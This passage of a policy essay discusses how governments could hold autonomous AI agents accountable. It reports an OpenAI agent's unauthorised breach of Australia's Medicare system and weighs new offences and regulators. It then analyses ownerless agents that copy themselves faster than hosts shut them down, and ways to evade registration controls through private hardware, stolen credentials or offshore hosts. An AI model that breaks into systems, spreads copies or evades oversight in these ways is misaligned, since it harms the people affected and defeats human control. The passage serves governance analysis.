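Existing criminal law may not have covered what happened. Writing about similar incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore explains in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* that prosecutors must prove a person intended the unauthorised access. This could be hard when an AI model acts on its own or outside its instructions. The firm adds that collecting evidence across borders would also be difficult and slow. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare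 breach* (2026).

European regulators had a law that clearly applied to Clearview but could not collect the fines. Australia had almost the opposite problem. The company it was dealing with sells to Australians, answered the government's questions and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry, but Australia may have had no suitable offence to charge it with. Australia's problem is easier to fix, because a parliament can write a new offence but cannot easily reach a company's assets in another country.

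The government is now trying to fix this. On 10 November it released and accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies. One is that officials consider a new offence for a company that develops an AI model which causes harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm." Prosecutors would then not have to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in. Another is that officials consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a set time.

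Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and the new laws may also bring stricter oversight of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). These powers would let Australia act through its market and through hardware on its territory, and rely less on American courts.

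Fines may not deter companies this rich. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough" and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. A fine that a company barely notices is a small s in the test, so even certain punishment would not deter it much. Prison for an executive would be a far larger sanction, but Australia could impose it only if the executive visited Australia or the United States agreed to extradition.

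Nearly everything Australia did depended on a company being behind the agent. Its officials learned of the break-in from OpenAI's email, twelve weeks after it happened. If an ownerless agent had done the same, nobody would have reviewed its past runs or sent an email, and the government might never have found out. A "failure to prevent" offence could still apply to whoever developed the agent's model. But if that developer had published the weights years earlier in another country, prosecutors would have to argue about which reasonable steps it had failed to take and then find a way to punish it.

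### How far the offshore comparison goes

Nussbaum expects AI to follow the pattern of offshore finance, in which each layer of ownership is in a different country. In one of his examples, an oligarch owns a yacht in Sardinia and an apartment in Miami through companies in the Cayman Islands. A company in Jersey controls those companies, and a trust in Liechtenstein owns the Jersey company. Investigators have to get past every layer, and each government involved can be slow or unhelpful.

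He expects governments to respond as they did to money laundering, by making large technology companies check their customers, as banks must, and by setting up cross-border task forces. But he warns that this collective effort "may not work very well." Wealthy companies can hire lawyers to find the gaps, countries compete for the business, and rules change more slowly than technology. Firms still shift profits to tax havens after decades of countermeasures, which supports his pessimism.

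Money can sit untouched in Jersey for twenty years, but an agent has to run to be of any use, so it needs a host and has to keep paying for electricity and compute. Each payment goes to someone a government might be able to stop. A tax haven also needs little more than a law and some lawyers, while a haven for large numbers of agents would need data centers and a supply of foreign chips.

The oligarch's apartment also shows a limit to offshore finance. The companies that own it may be in the Cayman Islands, but an American court can seize the apartment because it is in Miami. People hide money offshore so that they can spend it in places they like, and those places usually have working courts. Agents that serve customers in large, rich countries are exposed in the same way. The comparison is closest for an agent that works and spends its income entirely outside the enforcer's territory.

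In 2023, when the most capable models belonged to large companies with a lot to lose, Nussbaum predicted that smaller and less careful organisations would get them too. His prediction has since come true through open-weight models. His example of a firm selling election misinformation also suits offshore operation better than bookkeeping does, because the buyer wants secrecy and doesn't need a licensed supplier.

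### Few agents or none

When Qu and colleagues argue that central control would make self-sovereign agents rare but not eliminate them, they rely partly on the agents' ability to copy themselves. An agent's copies persist if they create new ones faster than others shut them down:

λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>

Suppose there are ten copies, and each creates another every ten weeks on average. If hosts shut down 5% of the copies each week, the total grows by about 5% a week and reaches about 126 after a year. If hosts shut down 15% a week, the total shrinks by about 5% a week, and probably one copy or none would be left after a year. These rates are invented, but they show that a moderate increase in enforcement can turn growth into decline.

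A determined group of enforcers could wipe out every copy of a particular agent, particularly if they also made it harder to rent new servers. Qu and colleagues' second reason for expecting some agents to survive is that people would keep launching them. They point out that someone acting out of ideology, curiosity or malice may not fear legal liability, especially if launching an agent is cheap and anonymous. This seems right, and it means enforcers would have to keep looking for new agents to keep the number low.

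How much a few survivors matter depends on the rule. If 99% of the companies in the bookkeeping country had signed accounts and 1% used an ownerless agent, the regulator could reasonably call the signature rule a success. If the rule were a ban on helping people make biological weapons, one agent could be too many. Qu and colleagues argue that rare agents can still have large effects, and compare them to early malware and botnets (networks of computers that criminals control remotely).

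A rule can therefore bind nearly everyone and still be optional for a few. Even if some agents survived by needing very little from anyone, that would not show that the bookkeeping firm could do the same, because it depends on customers and suppliers.

Qu and colleagues suggest that governments should act on an agent's surroundings rather than on the agent. For example, hosts could watch for unusual patterns in how software rents servers, and sensitive services could check that a user is human. Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson proposed something similar in August 2026 for agents that nobody can trace to an accountable person. According to Broughel's description of their essay, governments would make cloud companies, payment services and other businesses liable for dealing with an agent that had not registered and set aside capital. The agent could remain unregistered, but few lawful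 businesses would deal with it. Other industries already work this way. Heim and colleagues note that airlines, for instance, have to check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board.

Broughel objects that an agent with a strong reason to avoid the system could use private hardware, stolen credentials or cryptocurrency, and Cowen and Pearson largely concede this. The rule would mostly catch agents that were fairly law-abiding anyway. Broughel still thinks the rule could be worthwhile, because banks' identity checks have the same flaw and nobody abandons them for it. A bookkeeping agent that wanted ordinary clients would probably register, but one that didn't want them could still look for a host in a country that had not adopted the rule.
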